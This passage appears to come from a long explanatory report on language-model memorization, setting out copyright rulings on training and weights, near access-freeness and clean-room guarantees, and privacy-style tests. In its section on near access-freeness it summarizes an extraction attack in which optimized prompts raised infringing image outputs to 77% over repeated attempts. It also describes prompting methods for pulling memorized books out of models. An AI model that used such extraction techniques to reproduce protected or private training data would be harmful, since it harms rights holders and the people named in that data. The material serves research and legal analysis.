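Bibas had gone further in 2025, in a passage quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). He wrote that an editor who identifies the important words and cuts the rest expresses an idea about what matters in the opinion. His reasoning seems to cover even a headnote that repeats a judge's sentence exactly. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the Third Circuit left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

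Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. The objection has some force, because there may be only a few accurate ways to state a narrow point of law in a sentence or two. But the ruling covers only headnotes whose wording differed clearly from the opinion's, which suggests the editors had some choice in how to write them.

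#### Fair use

US law permits some copying without permission as fair use, and courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. Brinsa describes how the Third Circuit dealt with each:

- **Purpose**: ROSS never showed a headnote to its users, but it used the headnotes to build a tool for finding relevant law, which is what Westlaw uses them for. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best".
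- **Nature of the work**: the headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS.
- **Amount**: ROSS said that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that ROSS had taken more than it needed.
- **Effect on the market**: ROSS meant its product to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch.

ROSS relied on cases in which courts had let software companies copy code because they needed to copy it to reach its unprotected functions. The Third Circuit found that ROSS had no such need, since it could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions. Using the headnotes was merely easier, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

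#### Why the court set generative AI aside

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI" because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. This matters most for the question of purpose. Claims Journal notes that companies with generative models defend their training as fair use by arguing that the models turn copyrighted material into something new, which ROSS couldn't argue about its output. Haviv and colleagues cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case in which a court held that copying books to train Claude was fair use.

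The reasoning could still affect cases about generative models. If a developer trains a model on a publisher's work to compete with that publisher, the publisher will probably argue that training is only a step towards the same purpose, as it was for ROSS. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect such arguments almost immediately.

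Thomson Reuters won without showing that ROSS's model had memorized any headnotes. The copying took place in the memos, before training began. An extraction test on the finished search engine would have been irrelevant, because the engine could output only passages from public judicial opinions.

### Memorized but free, reworded but infringing

Haviv and colleagues conclude that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model's output can fall on either side of both lines:

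| Output | Would a 50-token test flag it? | Does it copy protected expression? |
|---|---|---|
| A long passage of "The Raven", word for word | Yes | No, the poem is in the public domain |
| A page of a recent novel, word for word | Yes | Yes |
| The novel's characters and scenes, retold in new words | No | Possibly |
| The novel's general theme, in a new story | No | No |

Even in the second row, a defence such as fair use might apply, and a court would still have to decide who is responsible for the output. (Whether the weights themselves are a copy is a further dispute.)

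The third row is the hardest for extraction research to deal with. It also includes the ChatGPT picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident, because copyright can protect a distinctive character in scenes its creator never imagined. A model may have learned the character from thousands of different images without storing any one of them closely enough to reproduce it.

Extraction tests therefore detect possible infringement better for some kinds of work than for others. In a factual news article, copyright protects little beyond the wording, so a search for long verbatim matches will find most of the copying that could infringe. The same search can miss a great deal of such copying from a novel, because a model trained never to repeat 50 tokens of *The Hunger Games* could still retell the book scene by scene.

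## Whether model weights are a copy of a work

When a chatbot prints a page of a recent novel, a court can compare the page with the book. Whether the chatbot's weights are themselves a copy of the book is a separate question. If they are, the developer made that copy during training, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another, even if the model never outputs a passage from the novel.

A chatbot's output doesn't always show whether its weights contain a text. The weights may hold a text that a filter keeps from every user, and a chatbot may reproduce an article that isn't in its weights because it has just fetched the article from the web. Judges paid little attention to whether the weights themselves are a copy until November 2025, when courts in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart. *Persistence of memorization*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, explains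 why copyright owners now care so much about this question. If training on their works turns out to be lawful, their next best argument is that the trained model is itself an infringing copy.

### The US definition of a copy

Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" by any method and from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. To be fixed, the work must be stable enough to allow this "for a period of more than transitory duration".

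Weights could meet this definition, since a computer is a material object and a stored book needn't look like a book. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by Lemley and Cooper, finds the statute a poor guide, partly because it contradicts itself. The statute counts a work as fixed only if the author made or authorized the embodiment, so on a literal reading no unauthorized copy could ever infringe. Courts ignore this problem, but because of it they can't settle a hard case from the wording alone.

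Fixation is easy to establish for an ordinary file because the file gives the same result every time it is opened. Even a JPEG, which discards some of a photograph's detail to save space, always shows the same picture. A model's weights don't change between runs either, but the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one run and something else on the next.

US courts have dealt with few comparable cases. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court held that a garden was not fixed because plants keep changing, a ruling that Lemley and Cooper think went too far. Courts have accepted that video games are fixed, even though each player sees a different sequence of scenes, because the scenes draw on stored images. Lemley and Cooper expect a different answer for a game such as *No Man's Sky*, which uses an algorithm to generate a planet when a player arrives, so a planet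 nobody has visited isn't stored anywhere.

Another question is how much a user has to put in to get the work out. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, because anyone who measures it in exactly the right way and converts the result into letters can get the day's lead article. Microsoft Word likewise contains every letter of *Hamlet*, but a user has to type the play to get it out.

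These comparisons fail for strongly memorized text, such as the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B. The user supplies only the opening words, so the rest must come from the weights.

### One success in a thousand attempts

It is harder to say whether the weights contain a copy of a passage that appears only once in 1,000 runs. The other 999 outputs weren't stored in the weights. If a model stored every text it could output, even one small enough to run on a single computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems inconsistent to say that the one matching output was stored when the others were not.

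Lemley and Cooper take this argument seriously but reply that each of the other outputs might have had a chance of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorized passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. In that case, training has plainly left something in the weights that favours that passage.

The number of attempts also depends on how the user generates text. Beam search keeps track of several promising continuations at once instead of picking each token at random, and it gives the same result every time. If a passage has a probability of 0.1% but is far more likely than any alternative, beam search will often find it on the first attempt. The same weights can therefore produce a passage rarely under random sampling but almost always under beam search.

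Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, under copyright law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. Their definition of memorization includes anything that someone could reconstruct from the model by any means, so ease of extraction doesn't matter. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of weights in a 2025 report, though Lemley and Cooper note that the report cited no case in support.

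In a later article, Cooper and Lemley draw a narrower line, expecting courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is fairly easy to extract. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract from it. If extracting a work takes thousands of attempts, they think the weights probably hold only the ingredients of a copy. They call this conclusion tentative, and it is a prediction about current law, not the rule they would prefer. Lemley has represented developers in several of the lawsuits, although he had no clients in this area as of July 2026.

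Both positions have awkward results. Lemley and Cooper accept that, under their test, a model could come to contain a copy because researchers had found a better way to extract text, even though nobody had changed the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition avoids this problem, but it could make a model a copy of text that no user would ever see.

### What US courts have said about memorization

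No US court has decided whether a model is a copy of a work it memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation or a film version) of everything in its training data. In 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that claim "nonsensical". A derivative work must be substantially similar to the original, and training on a book doesn't by itself make a model similar to it.

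In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. In one of the cases, *Kadrey*, a group of authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge considered memorization only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and found little proof that the models regurgitated them. He did not analyse whether the weights were copies. His finding on regurgitation fits the extraction results for *Sandman Slim*, which the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote.

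In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors argued that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed this without deciding it, and still held that the training was fair use. The authors had not alleged that infringing text reached any user of Claude. His ruling suggests that memorization doesn't automatically defeat a fair use defence, but leaves open what would happen if infringing text did reach users.

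### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics by nine well-known German writers. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued over two models, 4 and 4o. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

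The court had strong evidence of memorization. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, simple prompts such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]" reliably produced copies or near copies. The judges reasoned that the matches were too long, complex and close to be coincidences, so the lyrics had to be in the models.

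Extraction researchers draw much the same inference from long matches, but they would also want a matched control. The prompts here contained little more than a title, so the user can't have supplied the words.

The court found the lyrics in the models and held that they were "reproducibly fixed" there. It said it did not need to settle how memorization works in detail. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the judges treated weights like other forms of storage to which the reproduction right already applies, such as compressed files. It was enough that someone with suitable tools could make the work perceptible again "with some probability".

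The judges could reach this result more easily than a US court could. The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers temporary as well as permanent reproduction, in any form and in whole or in part, so they did not have to decide whether the lyrics were fixed for more than a transitory period. They also didn't say how likely a model must be to output a passage for its weights to count as a copy. Simple prompts reliably produced the lyrics, so the case did not raise the problem of a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

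OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that this exception could cover the preparation of training data, but held that it did not cover the lyrics in the weights. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the exception assumes that preparatory copying does not affect the owners' commercial interests, and the court did not regard a lasting copy of the lyrics as preparation.

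Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as confirming that the exception covers training as long as the model doesn't memorize. A developer would find this hard to rely on, because nobody can predict exactly which texts a model will memorize. The court granted GEMA an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and damages. The case was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

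### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy and that Stability AI had brought it into the country.

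The judge found that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that any single image had only a limited effect on them. She concluded that the weights were a different kind of record, created during training, and did not store or reproduce the photographs.

Figures from Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, support her conclusion for most images. He said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes:

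2 to 4 billion bytes ÷ 2 billion images = 1 to 2 bytes per image

That is about the space one or two letters of text take up. But this is only an average, and Stable Diffusion did memorize the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz.

The evidence in the two cases was therefore very different. GEMA showed the Munich court close copies of particular lyrics. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy, so it did not try to prove that the weights held particular photographs. The High Court in London rejected that argument, but its ruling offers little guidance on a model that demonstrably reproduces a claimant's work. The court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

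### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA won a second case in Munich on 31 July 2026, against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six musical works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that the training data for its v3 model included these works, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its model held only mathematical patterns and that the weights had no room for even 1% of the training data. It blamed any resemblance on GEMA, which had entered 338 prompts containing the songs' full lyrics.

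The argument about space is weak, because six songs would take up far less than 1% of the training data. The argument about prompts is better, because if a user types in all the lyrics, a song with the same lyrics isn't evidence that the model memorized them. The evidence of memorization has to come from the music. The court carried out its own musicological analysis, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. A useful control would have been to give Suno the lyrics of songs newer than its model and see how closely the resulting music resembled the real songs.

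The court held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns and correlations that a model normally extracts. This resembles computer scientists' definition of memorization, and the judges drew on computer science research that the parties had submitted. They did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design. An MP3 file also leaves out part of the original sound, but it is still a copy of the song.

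According to CMS, the court found that Suno infringed the right of reproduction by storing the songs in the model, and the right to make them available to the public by supplying them to users. The court also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The judgment was not yet final when the court issued it, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA.

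### Objections to the Munich rulings

Several scholars think the Munich court misunderstood the technology in its OpenAI judgment. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argues that the court was wrong about how machine learning works and mislabeled memorization as reproduction. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that by treating an incidental effect of training as infringement, the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for text and data mining.

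When a model recites a song after a request that gives only the title, the lyrics must be in the weights in some form, though not as they would be in a text file. Copyright already covers compressed files that bear no visible resemblance to the original. TechnoLlama objects to some of the court's language but agrees that a reproduction took place. Wyczik's point about the exception is harder to answer. If some memorization is unavoidable in a large model, an exception that excludes all memorization may protect very little training in practice.

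Haviv and colleagues, who argue for separating memorization from copyright, raise a different objection about the role of the user. They compare extraction to reconstructing what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The scan contains information about the picture, but a recognizable image appears only after a separate program processes the scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such program, since the model itself generates the text. A prompt affects whether memorized text comes out, but it doesn't put the text into the weights.

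The reply is convincing when the prompt contains only a song title, but less so when it contains most of the work. A court deciding what the weights contain therefore has to discount any text the user supplied.

### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for all member states but hasn't yet. Its first case on generative AI comes from Hungary, where Like Company, a publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The case was still before the Court in mid-November, according to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026).

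Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concern training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer them. Szpunar found nothing to show that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The publisher's right covers "online use" of a press publication, and he doesn't regard training as such a use.

He nevertheless discusses training at length and concludes that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction. That discussion includes a subsection on "the trained model in itself". But he treats the whole subject as hypothetical and warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional, so the opinion is weak authority on whether weights are a copy.

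Szpunar's main advice concerns Gemini's answers, which the chatbot can base on news articles it looks up while responding. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), he thinks this can infringe if the articles' form of expression is systematically recognizable in the answers, to the point that users no longer need the originals. A publisher could win on this basis even if the weights held none of its text.

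Hungarian courts have sent two more cases about generative AI and copyright to the Court of Justice, so it may have another chance to rule on training.

### Damages, injunctions and destruction

If weights do contain a copy of a work, the work's owner has a claim even if the model never outputs it. A fairly small amount of protected expression is enough. Every download of the model then makes another copy of the work, so this affects developers who publish their weights more than companies that keep them private. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make what it has memorized any more harmful.

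A developer would still have defences in the United States. A court might hold that the copy in the weights is fair use for the same reasons as the training. It might also find the copying too trivial to matter, as one court did in 2008 when a film showed a pinball machine in the background. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending that idea to text that users can rarely extract from a model, but no court has done so yet.

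If the defences fail, US law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, in addition to damages and an injunction. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Unlike destroying pirated books, destroying a model would also destroy everything the developer had lawfully trained it to do, which is one reason for a judge to prefer a milder order.

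A developer could license the works instead, but it would first have to find out which ones its model had memorized. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3, which is only a small part of Llama's training data.

Lemley and Cooper would rather change the law to cover only copies that reach people, so that a model's outputs could infringe but its weights could not. They suggest that courts might reach the same result without new legislation by comparing weights to the temporary copies that computers make while streaming a video. Two US appeals courts have held that copies lasting only a few seconds aren't fixed. But weights last as long as someone keeps the file, so judges would have to stretch the comparison.

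In the Suno judgment, the court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters or other data structures in its model, and to stop offering that model in Germany. A filter that blocks the songs would not satisfy the storage order, because the songs would still be in the weights. Suno could train a new model without them, or try to remove them from the existing one, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can remove a work from a trained model completely.

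## Using one field's test in another field

A copyright owner can sue when a song or a chapter appears in a model's outputs, but by then the developer has trained and released the model. Some computer scientists have tried to give developers a guarantee in advance by adapting ideas from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. Critics argue that privacy and copyright protect different things, so a test designed for one will produce wrong results for the other.

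### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a condition called near access-freeness. It builds on the role of access in US infringement cases by comparing a model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y that p can produce:

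log₂ [p(y | x) ÷ safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k

Adding up the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives a limit on copying:

Pr[p copies C] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe_C copies C]

For example, if the safe model needs 3 bits per token to encode a 50-token passage from a novel, its chance of writing that passage by accident is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. With k = 20, the main model's chance is at most 2⁻¹³⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁹. With k = 150, the main model could recite the passage every time and still satisfy the bound. Vyas and colleagues don't say which k is acceptable, because a poem and a photograph contain different amounts of information.

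They also showed how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every output, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In one of their examples, each model recites a work from its own half of the data half the time:

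| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model has memorized a different work, but the combined model never outputs either work. Its other outputs are at most twice as likely as under either model, so k is 1 bit.

A variant of this method starts with a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is much more likely under that model than under one of the half-data models. Vyas and colleagues tried this on a small image generator after adding enough copies of two pictures to make up about 2% of the training data. The variant rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 images it let through was a copy. The guaranteed k was about 501 bits, far below the roughly 7,680 bits needed to encode a typical image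 in that collection, so the chance of an exact copy was negligible.

This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy in one important way, because it covers only what the model outputs. A model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still pass. Meeting the condition would therefore give a developer no defense under the Munich rulings, which treated memorized songs in the weights as copies.

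#### A limit on the average

Vyas and colleagues also allow a looser version of the condition, in which the average of the logarithm, rather than its maximum, stays below k. This average can be low even if the model occasionally copies. For example, a model that behaves like the safe model 99% of the time and recites the 50-token passage the other 1% has an average of only about 1.4 bits. They rule this out by assuming that the logarithm is seldom far from its average, but a model with a few strongly memorized passages may not satisfy that assumption.

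*Anchored Decoding* (2026) mainly uses the average version. It uses a safe model, trained only on permissively licensed text, to restrain a more capable model that may have memorized protected works. The limit applies to the whole output, which matters because small allowances add up. Half a bit per token comes to 25 bits over 50 tokens and 500 bits over 1,000.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) describes a simpler method, which is to generate n outputs from a safe model and pick one by any rule. This makes no output more than n times as likely, so choosing the best of 64 uses at most 6 bits, however long the text is. But the result can only be as good as the best output the safe model generates.

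### Too strict and too lenient

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests of this kind are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because they limit the influence of a whole work, while copyright leaves much of a work free for others to use. In one US case, a court let the broadcaster CBS draw heavily on a writer's theory about the fate of the gangster John Dillinger, because the theory and its evidence counted as facts. A model trained without that writer's books would rarely produce the theory, so a small k would keep it out of the main model's output, even though anyone may repeat it.

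Fair use raises the same problem. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied a good deal of "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court did not hold them liable. A model that had never encountered the song could hardly have written the parody.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is hard to allow parodies by training the song's safe model on the song, so that it learns to write parodies but not copies. Every safe model would have to learn from the song, because the main model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works at once. If the safe model for an unrelated novel has learned nothing from the song, it will give the parody a tiny probability, and the main model must then do so too.

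The tests can also be too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph. If a developer treats that model as safe only because the photograph is missing from its training data, the guarantee does not protect her.

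Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts both criticisms but thinks they target a claim that nobody made. A mathematical condition can be useful without matching copyright law, as long as meeting it is enough to prevent infringement. Cohen concentrates on conditions that are too lenient, because they fail to prevent infringement, while conditions that are too strict make the developer give up some lawful outputs.

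### How copying gets past the bound

Cohen proves that a model can be near access-free and still let a user copy its training data word for word. In the first proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the main model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, "2" with the second bit, and so on. Each answer has a probability of 100% under the main model and 50% under the safe one, so k is only 1 bit. But a user who sends enough prompts gets the entire dataset.

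Lowering k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the main model can still give the right bit about 53.6% of the time, and the user can repeat each prompt and take the more common answer.

The second proof needs only one prompt. It concerns the method of taking the lower of two models' probabilities for each output, then rescaling. This method has no fixed k, so its guarantee can be strong for one prompt and empty for another. Cohen imagines a training method that builds a lookup table matching each work's ideas to its full text. A user describes a book of rhyming advice about getting through life. The model trained on the half of the data that contains Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* outputs the book with certainty, while the other model gives it a tiny probability. The lower probability is tiny for the book and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the book's probability to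 100%.

No developer would build either model on purpose, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary settings. But he describes some experimental evidence of the second problem, from an attack by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, 0.40% of single attempts produced an infringing image, and specially optimized prompts raised this to 8.52%. With repeated attempts, the rates rose to 13.64% for original captions and 77.36% for optimized prompts. The experiment used a modified version of the protection, so the original guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

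Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also raise a legal objection. Someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness provides no such defence. If it helps a developer, it does so by making similar outputs unlikely.

### A clean room for the user

Cohen's own definition depends on what the user does. Anyone can make a model copy a book by pasting the book into the prompt, and no developer can prevent that. A reasonable guarantee would protect people who do nothing to cause the copying.

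The name comes from a practice in the software industry. A company that wants to build a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but keeps the original away from them, so any similarity in their work must be independent. Cohen imagines the user working with a model trained in the same way, on data without the work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if:

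- whenever a user's chance of copying any such missing work in the clean room is at most β,
- the same user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ.

This definition closes the gaps in near access-freeness. It covers everything the user does, including sending thousands of prompts and editing the results, so collecting one bit at a time no longer gets around it. It also allows for a user who knows a work's ideas, which rules out the lookup table. The clean room excludes derived works, so removing Goldsmith's photograph means removing Warhol's portraits too. Only substantial similarity to a protected work counts as copying, so a model can still repeat a fact.

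#### When differential privacy is enough

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. It may contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Removing a work from a golden dataset changes at most one item, and differential privacy limits the effect of exactly that change. If N is the number of protected works that the dataset draws on, the guarantee holds for:

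κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

N appears because the user might copy any of the works, and the proof simply adds up the risks.

Cohen compares a novelist, who might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying, with someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept one in ten. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, the formula requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which don't follow from its formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could reach 10⁻⁶ or perhaps 10⁻⁹. If so, that person could just about meet the requirement for the toast but would fall far short for the novel. Adding up the risks across works is very pessimistic, though, since a realistic picture of a bird won't resemble the Cat in the Hat.

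Golden data is the larger obstacle, because someone has to decide which items derive from a common source. That is a legal judgement and may depend on works outside the dataset. Cohen thinks it is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, which is enough for some fine-tuning, and hopeless for the data used to train a large language model. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless either, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule under which the developer pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check this by examining the data.

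### Privacy research as evidence in court

Lawyers also cite the results of privacy research directly. Nicholas Carlini led several of the first extraction studies, and both sides in copyright suits have quoted them. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, warns against this for three reasons. The studies looked for personal information such as phone numbers, not creative work. They used prompts designed to find the worst case, so they don't describe ordinary use. And they reported a lower bound on how much a model had memorized, not an estimate of the total.

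Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2 by hand and found that 600, a third of them, were memorized. Some people have wrongly cited 600 as the full extent of the model's memorization. In a case about image generators, a court filing contrasted 109 copied images with 175 million generated ones. The researchers had generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training pictures, so 350,000 would be the fairer comparison. Carlini advises against drawing conclusions about copyright even from that rate, since a search for artworks might have found many more copies. He thinks lawyers can conclude from the studies only that models sometimes output their training data.

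Haviv and colleagues go further and argue that extraction doesn't show that a model contains a copy. (Four of the five also wrote *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*) They contrast extraction with opening a PDF, which any standard program can do without knowing what the file says. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains just as much information, but arguably isn't a copy. They say extraction is more like recovering a deleted file with special tools and a good idea of what was in it. Researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, used other passages of the novel as prompts.

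They also cite a US case about a cable company whose customers could record television programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they chose what to record. By analogy, the person who writes the prompt may be responsible for the output. Haviv and colleagues would have researchers examine outputs instead of weights, and ask:

1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
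2. Is the similarity literal or not?
3. Does it persist across different prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the work?

#### Why extraction still matters

A well-designed extraction study answers the fourth question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper argue that a valid procedure rules out the prompt as the text's source. In their Harry Potter test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the book's opening words, and its output matched the book by 99.2% on simple measures. Most of the differences were in formatting and American spelling.

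The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote a different story in a similar voice and reproduced none of the text. It had learned something about the book, because it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. If extraction only rebuilt books from a researcher's prior knowledge, it should have worked on both books.

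The cable case doesn't undermine this evidence, because it concerns who is responsible for making a copy, not where the text came from. A long extracted passage is very good proof of copying, because it leaves the developer little room to claim independent creation. It doesn't, however, show that copyright protects what was copied. Cooper's criticisms of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also limit the argument to studies that find long matches, use prompts that don't give the text away, and include matched comparisons with unseen works.

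### One page through every test

An invented example shows how the fields differ. A blog post by a retired laboratory technician appears exactly once in a model's training data. The post opens with a distinctive 50-token paragraph. It mentions that a former colleague, Ada Morrow, has a rare illness. It then describes a general method for growing cells, which hazard evaluators count among the skills needed to produce a virus.

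The table gives invented probabilities, averaged over many training runs, for models trained with and without the post. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Output | With the post | Without it | Difference | Ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact paragraph, given the post's title | 20% | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.20 | 97.3 |
| The right illness, when a user asks about Morrow | 60% | 2% | 0.58 | 4.9 |
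| A working method, in any wording | 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last two columns put the items in a different order. Subtraction ranks the illness first, because the post changes that answer most often. The ratio ranks the paragraph first, because a model without the post would essentially never write it. So the choice of formula affects the verdict before anyone considers what the items are:

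| Test | Paragraph | Illness | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's memorization score, with a cut-off of 0.5 | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Differential privacy with ε = 2 | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| 50-token extraction with matched controls | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Near access-freeness with k = 20 | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Copyright law | Probably flagged | Passes | Passes |
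| Gap in a benchmark score | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hazard evaluation | Passes | Passes | Flagged |

**Privacy.** With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the post could raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 7.4. The right answer about Morrow could appear at most 15% of the time, so a model that gives it 60% of the time can't have been trained with that guarantee. The same limit rules out the paragraph, even though the paragraph reveals nothing about anyone, because differential privacy doesn't depend on what a record says. A data protection authority would care only about the illness, which a 50-token extraction test misses, as it would miss a date of birth.

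**Copyright.** A court would probably protect the paragraph if it is original, subject to defences such as fair use. The illness is a fact and the method is a method, so anyone could use either. Near access-freeness gives the same results here, but only because of the value of k. At 20 bits, the paragraph's probability can't exceed about 10⁻²⁴, while the illness is well within the limit. Lowering k to 4 would cap the probability of the right answer about Morrow at 32%, which is stricter than copyright requires but still much too lenient to protect a patient's privacy. Vyas and colleagues make the same point about medical diagnoses, where leaking a few bits can seriously breach privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright.

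**Benchmarks.** Only the method is likely to appear in a biology test. The post raises the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points, so it barely distorts the score. If the test question used the technician's wording, an overlap filter would still delete the post, even though the model would have done almost as well without the post.

The hazard evaluator focuses on the 90% and uses the column next to it mainly to guide the remedy. Deleting the post would leave a model that gives a working method 88% of the time, so the developer would have to remove much more of the training data or find another way to keep the method from users.

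A small change to the data alters several verdicts. Suppose another website quotes the paragraph, and researchers remove only the original post before training the comparison model. That model might now produce the paragraph 18% of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 0.15 bits and Feldman's score to 0.02. The paragraph would then pass the tests for both differential privacy and near access-freeness. An extraction test would still flag it, because unseen paragraphs score as low as before, and the technician's copyright claim would be just as strong. The verdict under Cohen's clean room would also stay the same, but only if someone has found the quotation and can exclude it along with the post.

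## Three meanings of unlearning

Suppose a developer deletes the technician's blog post and trains its model again. It can truthfully say that the new model has unlearned the post, but the model still gives a working method for growing cells 88% of the time. Whether the developer has succeeded depends on which of three aims it had:

- **Untraining** removes the effect of having trained on particular examples, which researchers call the forget set.
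- **Concept removal** removes a whole body of knowledge or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples.
- **Output suppression** stops a model from saying something, whether or not its weights still encode it.

### Untraining

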